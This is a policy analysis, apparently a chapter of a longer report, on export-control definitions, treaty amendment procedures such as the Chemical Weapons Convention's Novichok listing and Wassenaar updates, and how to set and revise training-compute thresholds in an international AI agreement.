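The defendants argued that "specially designed" meant designed only for a listed press, so it did not cover their panel, which also worked with an unlisted one. They had some good evidence. The American delegation had said at a 1975 meeting of the Western committee that then coordinated export controls, according to its minutes, that the term meant equipment "used solely for a particular purpose". Former officials had given the same explanation at industry seminars.

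A jury convicted the defendants, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he found "specially designed" too vague. The appeals court reinstated the convictions in 2004. It held that an item is specially designed for a listed product if its maker intended it for use with that product and it can be used that way, even if it has other uses. Judge Dyk pointed out that the defendants' reading would make evasion easy, since a designer could add a harmless use to any sensitive part. He is surely right, but the government had left exporters to work out the meaning of a criminal rule that its own officials explained differently.

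### The 2013 definition

The Commerce Department considered replacing the phrase "specially designed" with lists of specific parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012) explains that this would have taken many years, partly because the international control regimes also used the phrase in their lists and their members would have had to agree to each change. The department decided to define the phrase instead, and one of its nine aims for the definition was that nobody should have to "divine the intentions of the original designer" to apply it.

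The Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) adopted the final definition of "specially designed" in April 2013, and it took effect that October. The State Department uses essentially the same definition for military goods. The definition has two parts, a "catch" and a "release".

The catch covers anything whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that a list entry describes. It also covers any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item. This second part is so broad that on its own it would include the screws in a fighter aircraft.

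The release then frees a part, accessory or piece of software that meets any one of six conditions:

| Release | What it frees |
|---|---|
| 1 | Items that officials have formally ruled are not specially designed |
| 2 | Screws, bolts, washers, springs, wire, solder and similar small parts |
| 3 | Items equivalent to one used in an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product that is already in production |
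| 4 | Items developed for both controlled products and uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones |
| 5 | General-purpose items, developed with no particular product in mind |
| 6 | Items developed for lightly controlled and uncontrolled products, or only for uncontrolled ones |

"Lightly controlled" here means controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. For releases 4 to 6, the exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts.

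### A fuel pump

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explains the third release with the example of an aircraft fuel pump. A company makes the pump for a lightly controlled civil aircraft that is in production. A customer wants to install it in a military aircraft, where the space for it is a slightly different shape, so the company alters the casing.

1. The American list covers parts specially designed for military aircraft, so the definition applies.
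2. The altered pump is a part for use in a listed aircraft, so the definition catches it.
3. No official has ruled on the pump, and it isn't a fastener or another small part, so the first two releases don't help.
4. It has the same function and performance as the civil pump, and the company changed its shape only to make it fit. The third release therefore frees it.

If the company also uses a stronger material so that the pump works at higher pressure, the third release no longer applies. The company can rely on the fourth release only if its records show that it developed the stronger pump for civil aircraft as well. If it developed the pump for the military customer alone, the pump is specially designed. The bolts that hold the pump in place are released in either case.

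The third release applies regardless of a part's original purpose. A valve designed for a tank is released once an ordinary truck in production uses the same valve. This makes sense because a buyer could take the valve out of the truck, but it also gives a manufacturer a reason to put a sensitive part into a cheap product.

Releases 4 to 6 still depend on the designer's intentions. The department asks for documents showing those intentions so that officials do not have to guess. As a result, two identical parts can have different legal status because only one company kept its files.

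### How the two devices fail

The term "specially designed" tends to cover too much, because any part made for a listed product is controlled unless a release applies. It also misses general-purpose goods. An ordinary computer chip in a missile is not specially designed for missiles, even if the missile could not fly without it. A catch-all control can cover that chip if the exporter knows where it is going.

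Catch-alls fail when the exporter does not know the real end use, which a buyer can hide by lying or by using a trading company in another country. Honest exporters may also refuse harmless orders to avoid trouble, a form of over-inclusion that never appears in licensing records.

They also apply unevenly. If the Dutch government tells one company that its pumps need a licence, the notice does not bind a German competitor. EU governments normally have to share such decisions, but other governments need only give them "due consideration". The regulation has a better procedure for unlisted surveillance equipment. If all member states agree that a type of transaction needs a licence, the European Commission publishes the details for every exporter. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to turn repeated individual notices into a public rule.

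Political bargaining can lead governments to apply these controls unevenly over time. In 2025 the United States extended some restrictions on named buyers to companies those buyers owned. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the government suspended the change less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China.

### Evidence from enforcement

Individual cases show that governments can impose heavy penalties, but not how much illegal trade goes unnoticed. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. The United States had restricted exports to the university ten years earlier because of its supercomputers. Prosecutors said some employees had concealed who the real customer was. The restriction gave prosecutors a clear rule to enforce,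 but it did not prevent the sales.

Cases about "specially designed" have been slower and less certain. Quadrant Magnetics, a Kentucky company, sent drawings of magnets to China. The charges involved parts for F-16 and F-18 aircraft, according to JD Supra. The company argued that the 2013 definition was still too vague. An exporter can free a part from the controls by showing that an equivalent is in ordinary commercial use, but Quadrant called the search for equivalents a "guessing game", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR Specially Designed Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024).

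*Magnets Co. Must Face Export Control Violation Claims* (Smith, 2024) reported that the judge let the case proceed and ruled that Quadrant had to show that an exception applied. The trial ended in a mistrial in March 2025 because the government had withheld documents, according to *Mistrial Declared In Magnet Co. Export Control Violation Case* (Wilson, 2025). In the *Quadrant Magnetics LLC Plea Agreement* (2025), filed that December, the company admitted conspiring to send controlled drawings to China without a licence between August 2017 and November 2018.

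The plea came seven years after the last of those transfers. In the Fiber Materials case, the appeals court ruled sixteen years after the shipment. Such delays may be tolerable for magnets and presses, but if a court took seven years to decide whether a training run was illegal, people could copy the model many times before the ruling.

### Can a company know in advance?

The main legal objection to both devices is that a criminal law must tell people beforehand what it forbids. A company can measure a press chamber, but it can't measure whether a panel is "specially designed" or whether its doubts about a customer amount to knowledge. The objection is strongest when officials disagree among themselves, as they did before 2004.

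Governments reply that exporters can ask whether an item is controlled. Dyk stressed that the defendants were sophisticated businesspeople who could have requested a written opinion on their panel. Under the present rules, a company can ask the government to confirm that a part is not specially designed, and the Commerce Department publishes a *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* that takes exporters through the definition. For catch-alls, a government notice settles the question for the company that receives it. As under the drug analogue law, prosecutors usually also have to prove what the defendant knew.

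Courts have mostly accepted this reply. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), the First Circuit held that American arms export controls did not violate due process. But it overturned the convictions that depended on the military list, because the trial judge had not let the jury decide one element of the offence. The government could not simply have officials declare after the fact that the goods were on the list.

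The reply is reasonable for companies with lawyers and time to wait, but only if they can get a reliable answer. The Commerce, Defense and State departments must all agree to a favourable American ruling on "specially designed". The Fiber Materials defendants could not rely on what officials had said at seminars, and the 1975 minutes that supported their case were not public.

Only the recipient of a notice also learns from it what the law requires, and the notice may arrive after the company has spent most of its money. Under an AI treaty, a developer should be able to describe a planned training run and get a written answer by a fixed deadline, before it rents the chips. The answer should bind prosecutors in every member state as long as the developer keeps to its description. The treaty body should also publish its reasoning, without trade secrets, so that other developers don't have to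 ask the same question.

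## Changing the list

A developer who gets a written answer about a planned training run also needs to know how soon the rule could change. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, while the United States can change its chip rules in a day. Agreements also differ in how many states can block a change, and a drafter has to decide this together with how fast the list can change.

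### Two procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, changing the main text is much harder than changing the schedules. Any member may propose an amendment to the main text, which the OPCW's Director-General then circulates. The members meet to consider it only if at least a third of them (65 of 193) ask to within 30 days, and they can't meet until 60 days after circulation. At least 97 members must then vote in favour, and none against. The amendment binds all members 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

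One vote against an amendment defeats it. A state that votes for it and then fails to ratify it also blocks it for everyone, whereas a state that abstains does not. Wide support can delay an amendment, because more parliaments have to ratify it.

A simplified procedure covers all changes to the schedules, as well as technical and administrative changes to most other annexes:

1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General, who promptly passes it to all the others.
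2. Within 60 days of receiving it, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the convention.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, recommends adoption or rejection. Members acknowledge the recommendation within 10 days.
4. Members have 90 days from receiving the recommendation to object. If none does, it takes effect as the decision, without a vote or ratification.
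5. If any member objects, the conference of all members decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by two thirds of those voting.
6. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless the Council recommends or the conference sets a different period.

An unopposed change should therefore take about 360 days at most. A single objection delays a change but can't defeat it. Members also can't stall a change to the schedules by arguing that it isn't technical, because Article XV requires every such change to follow this procedure.

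### The Novichok amendment

The members first changed the schedules after the Salisbury attack.

| Date | Event | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit a joint proposal | 7 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own proposal | 9 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal | 10 |
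| 25 February 2019 | The Council recommends rejecting Russia's proposal | 12 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 13 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the joint proposal and a revised Russian one | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force | 27 |

Seven months passed before the procedure began. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that Guatemala raised the possibility of a change in April 2018. Two weeks later, Russia suggested that the Director-General draft one. But only a member state can make a formal proposal, and none did so until October.

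Officials then used almost all the time the treaty allowed. The Director-General's evaluation of the joint proposal took 59 days, and the Council made its recommendation on the 90th day. Russia dissociated itself from that decision but did not block it. Russia submitted its own proposal as a package of five parts. The OPCW's staff concluded that one part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council voted against the whole package largely for that reason.

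Russia objected to the Council's support for the joint proposal 85 days after the decision, shortly before the deadline. On the same day, Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's proposal. Both proposals therefore went to the November conference. In the meantime, Russia revised the fifth part of its proposal, and the United States and Britain responded positively, according to CBW Events (2019). The conference then adopted both proposals by consensus.

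Costanzi Research says the changes to Schedule 1 entered into force on 7 June 2020, 180 days after the Director-General's notification. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives the same date. Kelle gives 20 June, which is probably a slip. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says the changes entered into force for Canada only on 5 February 2021, although Article XV applies one date to all members.

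Russia's objection delayed the joint proposal by roughly eight months. Without it, the proposal could have entered into force by about mid-October 2019. But the delay also led to a more complete list. If Burundi had not objected too, Russia's proposal would have stayed rejected, and the chemicals that only Russia had proposed would have remained off the schedule.

A much longer delay came before anyone used the procedure, because the Western governments that knew of the agents by the 1990s kept quiet about them. Shorter deadlines would not have prevented this. An AI treaty could reduce such delays by letting its inspectors propose changes, since they may see new methods before any government is willing to discuss them publicly.

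The new entries also left a gap. In August 2020, two months after they took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Kelle reports that the agent's structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals.

### Wassenaar's annual cycle

Wassenaar's members revise their lists every year. An Experts Group works on the entries, and a plenary of all the members, usually held in December, approves changes by consensus. Each government then changes its own law "as soon as possible" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015), so there is no common deadline.

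The changes agreed in December 2014 reached American rules five and a half months later, on 21 May 2015. The computer limit agreed in December 2009 did not reach them until 2011, because the change required a report to Congress. The European Union did not apply the December 2025 changes until 20 November 2026. During these gaps, an exporter in one member country may need a licence for a product that a competitor in another can export without one.

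Correcting a badly written entry can take several rounds. In 2013 Wassenaar members added controls on intrusion software, which is used to break into computers. Security researchers complained that the wording also restricted the tools they use to find and report flaws. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) describes the exemptions members added that year for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

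### National controls adopted around Russia's veto

Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement became harder after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Members can evidently still agree to clarify or relax controls, but they have had much more trouble adding controls on new technologies such as advanced chips. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) says progress had "effectively stalled" because Russia vetoed new dual-use entries. That is too strong for the arrangement as a whole, because members still changed the list at the plenary on 3 and 4 December 2025, the latest with a published outcome. The Wassenaar Arrangement reported that they updated entries for lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed underwater lights and some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The next regular plenary was due in December 2026.

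In 2024, American and allied officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Russia was still a member at the end of 2025. EU ministers asked for further analysis of a law for "temporarily introducing new items" that Russia had blocked but most Wassenaar members wanted to control (Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024)).

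The EU eventually used its existing power to update its list by delegated act. A delegated act is a rule that the European Commission adopts under authority from an earlier law, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. For the dual-use list, each has two months to object and can extend that by two more.

The power normally covers changes agreed in the international regimes. The European Commission (2025) justified the additions on the grounds that all the EU's governments had accepted commitments to control the items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The governments accepted those commitments on 23 May 2025. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it entered into force on 15 November, just under six months after the commitments. A second round began in April 2026 and took about seven months.

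Other countries made similar changes. Britain adopted matching entries in December 2025. South Korea has controlled advanced computing chips since 1 September 2026, according to Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026). Norway was expected to follow the latest EU update, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Lists adopted separately sometimes have different limits. The EU's 2025 entry covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000, while the main American limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, at 4,992, was between the two. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the EU has since added data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 to just below 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. The A100's density is about 6.0, so the new entry, added a year after the first,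 should cover it.

Bypassing a veto this way suits export controls because the companies that make a product are often based in the countries that want to restrict it. It would work less well for reserved AI. If China blocked a lower training threshold, the other members could lower their own thresholds, but Chinese developers could continue as before.

A government acting alone can move faster still. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule was due to take effect on the day of publication, 19 November 2026, with 60 days for comments afterwards. It also formally repealed the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule, 18 months after the government had announced its end.

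The 20 per cent enrichment line has no amendment procedure, because the figure appears in many separate laws, contracts and guidelines. The missile regime's members can change their list by consensus, but when they could not agree on drones, the United States reinterpreted the rule for its own exports. If a treaty has no workable amendment procedure, governments may make the changes they want outside the treaty.

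### Procedures for AI thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained above a compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, for example to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object and can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Blocking a change in the Council takes a sufficient majority of governments, so no single government can veto one.

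California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires a yearly review of its main definitions but provides no quick way to change them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria are sensible, but only the legislature can change the definitions, and it has no deadline for doing so.

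The closest model for a consortium's treaty is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would create a technical body that can modify the training thresholds and an Executive Council that oversees it. The Council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could veto a change, and countries outside the Council would have no vote.

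The technical body's Director-General can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the Council's approval to continue. Scher and colleagues want quick decisions in case of algorithmic progress, and the technical body would monitor medium-sized training runs partly to detect such progress.

The draft sets no deadline for vetoing an ordinary change, so a developer can't be sure when the new number is final. It also doesn't stop the Director-General from issuing the same emergency change again after 30 days, so the temporary power could become permanent.

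### Speed and consent

The table compares the procedures by who can act, who can prevent a change and how long it takes.

| Procedure | Who proposes | Who decides | What blocks it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, main text | Any member | A majority of all members | One vote against, or one supporter that doesn't ratify | No limit |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Any member | The Council if nobody objects, otherwise the conference | More than a third of votes at the conference | About 12 months unopposed; 20 for Novichok |
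| Wassenaar lists | Any member | All members | Any member | Yearly, plus months or years for national law |
| EU additions to its export list | EU governments, through commitments | The Commission | Parliament or the Council | 6 to 7 months so far |
| EU AI Act threshold | The Commission | The Commission | Parliament or the Council | 3 to 6 months for objections |
| California's definitions | The department, in yearly advice | The legislature | The legislature | No limit |
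| MIRI draft, ordinary change | Technical body | Technical body | The United States or China | No deadline |
| MIRI draft, emergency change | Director-General | Director-General | No approval after 30 days | Immediate |

Governments may find the simplified procedure for chemicals harder to accept for AI, though its fixed deadlines and the lack of a single-state veto make it look like a good compromise. The ban on chemical weapons is in the main text, not the schedules, and one vote against can defeat an amendment to that text. If a compute threshold defines reserved AI, changing the number changes the ban itself. A government that accepts majority votes on inspection lists may not accept a majority vote that closes its leading AI laboratory.

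States sometimes accept being bound by changes they voted against. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the decision binds all members. Adding a new chemical needs an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

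An AI treaty could divide the power in a similar way. Two thirds of members, including most of those with large computing capacity, could lower the threshold by up to half each year. A larger cut, or a change from training compute to another measure, would need a full amendment. States would then know how far the threshold could drop in a year without their consent. But the treaty could fall behind if methods improved faster than the yearly cuts could match.

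#### Automatic indexing

States could avoid repeated votes by agreeing on a formula when they sign. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* years, a threshold that starts at *C* would be:

threshold after *t* years = C × 2^(−t/h)

Developers could look up next year's limit, and no government could hold up the change to win a concession. But the limit's accuracy depends on the estimate of *h*. Suppose the treaty starts at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the requirement halves every 12 months. After three years the limit is 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. If the requirement halves every eight months instead, it has fallen to about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP, so the limit is 2.8 times too high. If it halves every 18 months, the limit is half what it should be.

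Wassenaar's computer limit is a more extreme example. It rose by about 92 per cent a year between 1998 and 2005, when members adopted a new unit. A formula based on those seven years of good data would have raised the limit to about 25,000 weighted teraflops by 2021, about 350 times the 70 that members actually set.

The technical body could instead measure progress every year and put the result into the formula. This would correct errors sooner, but governments would argue about the measurement, and whoever made it would largely control the threshold. A cap on how much the threshold can change each year would limit the damage from a bad measurement.

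#### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces states to review a rule, but it also makes deadlock favor states that want the rule removed. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia can block new controls but cannot remove existing ones on its own. If every entry expired after five years unless all members renewed it, Russia could remove any control by refusing to renew it.

A ban on dangerous AI training should therefore not lapse automatically. The treaty could keep the old threshold in force until states agreed on a new one, or apply a lower one if they missed the deadline. The lower default would give governments that want to train larger models a reason to negotiate, but governments that prefer a stricter ban would gain by delaying. Keeping the old threshold is fairer, although it becomes less safe as methods improve. Expiry works better for exemptions, such as permission for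 a large medical model, because a developer who wants to renew one has a reason to supply new evidence.

#### Temporary emergency listing

A temporary listing lets officials act before getting consent. The American emergency control on fentanyl-related substances shows the value and the risk of this. It took effect long before Congress agreed on permanent rules, but Congress repeatedly extended the temporary measure, which lasted more than seven years.

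The MIRI draft's 30-day period avoids such a long wait but may be too short for governments to examine technical evidence. The OPCW's Council needed 90 days for the joint Novichok proposal. A 90-day period, with no second use of the power on the same evidence, would give states time to decide while still forcing a decision. The power should allow only stricter limits, since raising a threshold is never urgent in the same way.

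The treaty must also settle what happens to training already under way when the list changes. Under the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. On a plain reading, this would include a run that was lawful when it began. Letting every such run finish would be fairer to developers, but it could defeat the purpose of an emergency change. A better rule would pause the run, have inspectors secure the partly trained model, and require a decision within the same 90 days. If states then rejected the change, the developer could resume and claim the cost of the idle chips from the treaty body. The prospect of paying compensation would also discourage officials from making emergency changes on weak evidence.

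## Setting a training-compute line for AI

Even a treaty with a good procedure for changing its threshold needs a starting number. Most proposals base that number on training compute, partly because compute looks like AI's equivalent of uranium enrichment, a single figure that determines how the law treats an item. The comparison works fairly well before a training run begins, but much less well once a model exists.

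### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Governments have used compute thresholds to decide which developers must file reports, test their models or apply for an export licence. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above such a threshold.

| Source | Line | Training that counts | Duty above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
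| EU guidelines, 2025 | 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | All training | Document the model, summarise its training data, have a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | All training before release, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep it secure |
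| California's 2025 act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original run and later modifications | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety plan |
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training | Report plans, test results and security measures to the government |
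| US export rule of January 2025, since repealed | 10^26 operations | Training of models with unpublished weights | Obtain a licence to export the weights |
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | Each run | Report the run, get approval, accept monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 10^23 FLOP | Each run on an existing model | Banned |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | Each run | Banned |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a narrower set of examples. Synthetic data are training examples that another model generated.

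The MIRI draft would forbid a developer from training a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the same run would trigger only the lighter European duties and none under California's act. The draft's ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a serious risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold.

The texts also count operations differently. The American ones include integer operations, so switching to whole-number arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's total. The MIRI draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Training with 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower the count, while each 32-bit operation presumably counts as two.

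There is no standard method for measuring training compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They leave out test runs and everything after pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, think the exact method matters little, because the compute in pre-training runs grows about fourfold a year. That view is reasonable if crossing the line means filling in a form and testing the model, but much less so if a run of 9 × 10^23 operations is legal and one of 1.1 × 10^24 is a crime.

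### MIRI's reasons

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limits on capabilities would be better in principle than limits on training compute. MIRI uses compute because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model.

MIRI chose 10^24 mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at all intellectual work, or even an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and a model's prediction errors, can't settle this because they assume fixed methods and data, and because a lower error rate does not reliably show whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at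 an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard.

MIRI therefore set the line below the compute used to train leading models, although it does not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. The margin also allows for delay. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, when the same compute would produce a better model.

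Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many had openly released weights, so no treaty could stop people from using them. The draft treaty lets people keep using all existing models and limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The precedent supports a low limit on new training, but it doesn't extend to eliminating released models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

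The monitoring line at 10^22 FLOP has a more practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24. The draft requires larger clusters to be at declared sites, so a forbidden run on undeclared chips would be very slow.

These arguments justify a low line, but they don't justify choosing 10^24 over, say, 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24. MIRI calls its figures a best guess and admits that adopting them would be a gamble. Hafstad also had to choose a number within a range for uranium, but he had advice from a weapons laboratory, and no comparable evidence exists for AI.

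### Compute and enrichment compared

| | Enrichment | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator know the figure in advance? | Yes | Yes, from the planned model and data |
| Can an inspector measure it afterwards? | Yes, in a small sample | Not reliably from the model |
| Is any level physically safe? | Yes, below about 5 per cent | None known |
| Do better methods make the same level more dangerous? | Hardly | Yes |
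| What remains to be done after crossing the line? | Usually more enrichment, then building the weapon | Possibly nothing |

The main strength of a training-compute limit is that developers can know in advance whether they will exceed it. Like the operator of an enrichment plant, an AI developer can obey a numerical limit without predicting exactly what the result could do.

Once the work is finished, training compute is harder to verify than enrichment. An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment from a sample, but can count only a model's parameters, not the tokens in its training data. Suppose two models each have 10 billion parameters, but one was trained on 200 billion tokens and the other on 20 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, the first run took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and the second 1.2 × 10^24. Under the MIRI draft, the first run would need approval and the second would be illegal,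 yet the two model files are the same size. The second model would probably score higher on tests, but good data and methods could also explain a high score.

Inspectors therefore have to check the training process. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, and that these records could be used to calculate a run's total operations. This works as long as inspectors know where the chips are and have an unbroken record of their use. If they lose access for six months, they can't work out how many operations they missed by examining the models they find when they return. The IAEA has lost access in Iran for far longer than that.

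A more basic problem is that training compute has no known safe level. Uranium metal containing less than about 5 per cent uranium-235 cannot sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs, however much of it there is, so officials deciding where to draw the line had a firm lower bound. AI abilities don't always improve smoothly as training compute rises. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, only twice MIRI's monitoring line, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as right or wrong, and that the underlying improvement is gradual. Even if they are correct, a drafter needs to know when a model will succeed at a dangerous task, and that can't be read from a smooth curve of average error.

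The uranium line also leaves more time to respond after it is crossed, because a state with 20 per cent uranium would normally enrich it further and would still have to build a weapon. A developer that finishes a forbidden training run may already have the dangerous system. An AI line therefore needs a larger safety margin than the uranium line, even though drafters know less about where the danger begins.

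### How quickly the line would erode

If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, a saving by a factor of *s* takes:

years = ln(*s*) / ln(*r*)

The table applies this to the MIRI draft. A hundredfold reduction in the compute needed would bring a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP down to the monitoring line.

| Yearly progress | Tenfold saving | Hundredfold saving | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^24 FLOP |
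|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 3.9 × 10^21 |

The two lower rates are supported by published estimates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5 times a year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold progress a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that the trend in more recent data appears to be much faster, but gives no figure. The rows for sixfold and sixteenfold progress show how much the result depends on the rate. At sixteenfold progress, a developer could match the banned model within two years with a training run too small to require reporting.

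An average rate also hides sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A treaty body that lowered its threshold on a steady schedule would fall behind as soon as someone made a discovery that large, and might not know about the discovery if it were kept secret.

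As the compute requirement falls, inspectors need to find smaller clusters. If the requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, about five chips could do the work of 16 after one year, and less than one chip could do it after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be neither possible nor acceptable.

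Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on AI methods as well as training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. If that worked, the compute line would erode more slowly. But it would then depend on a second ban that is much harder to inspect, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and propose interviews and whistleblower protection to detect violations.

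Some writers would instead define the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better methods as economists adjust prices for inflation. A limit might be 10^24 FLOP at 2025 efficiency. This would track danger better, but there is no agreed way to calculate it, and the result depends on which capability is used to measure efficiency. A developer might also have to wait for an official estimate to learn whether its run was legal, which would give up the main advantage of counting operations.

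### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

After pre-training, developers usually improve a model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe that stage, the other stages added little to the total, and many different companies may fine-tune the same model. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. Yet improvements of all kinds made after pre-training could help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

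The point about small totals holds less well now. In July 2025 the American company xAI said it had trained its Grok 4 model with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pre-training. A rule that counted only pre-training could miss about half the compute used to train such a model. Counting all the training compute would correct the total, but the total would still be an imperfect proxy for capability, because a given amount of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than the same amount of pre-training.

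The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning but still permits up to 10^23 FLOP of further training, which is 2.5 per cent of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. A developer could therefore give that model more than the usual amount of fine-tuning, if inspectors approved the run. The limit applies to each run, and the definitions don't specify whether successive runs on one model are added together. Ten runs just below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval and would total almost 10^23.

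It is also unclear which operations count as part of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the attempts use about 10^23 FLOP. Training on the selected answers takes another 3 × 10^22. The run exceeds MIRI's limit for existing models if generating the attempts counts, but is well below it otherwise. The draft's broad definition of a training run probably includes this generation, but it should do so explicitly. The EU AI Act is clearer about a similar case, because it counts the generation of synthetic data.

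A developer can also use an existing model to write training data for a new one. The new model may acquire some of the older model's abilities with far less compute than the older one needed. Dozens of openly available models are above the line, so this is probably the easiest way to get a more capable model from a permitted training run.

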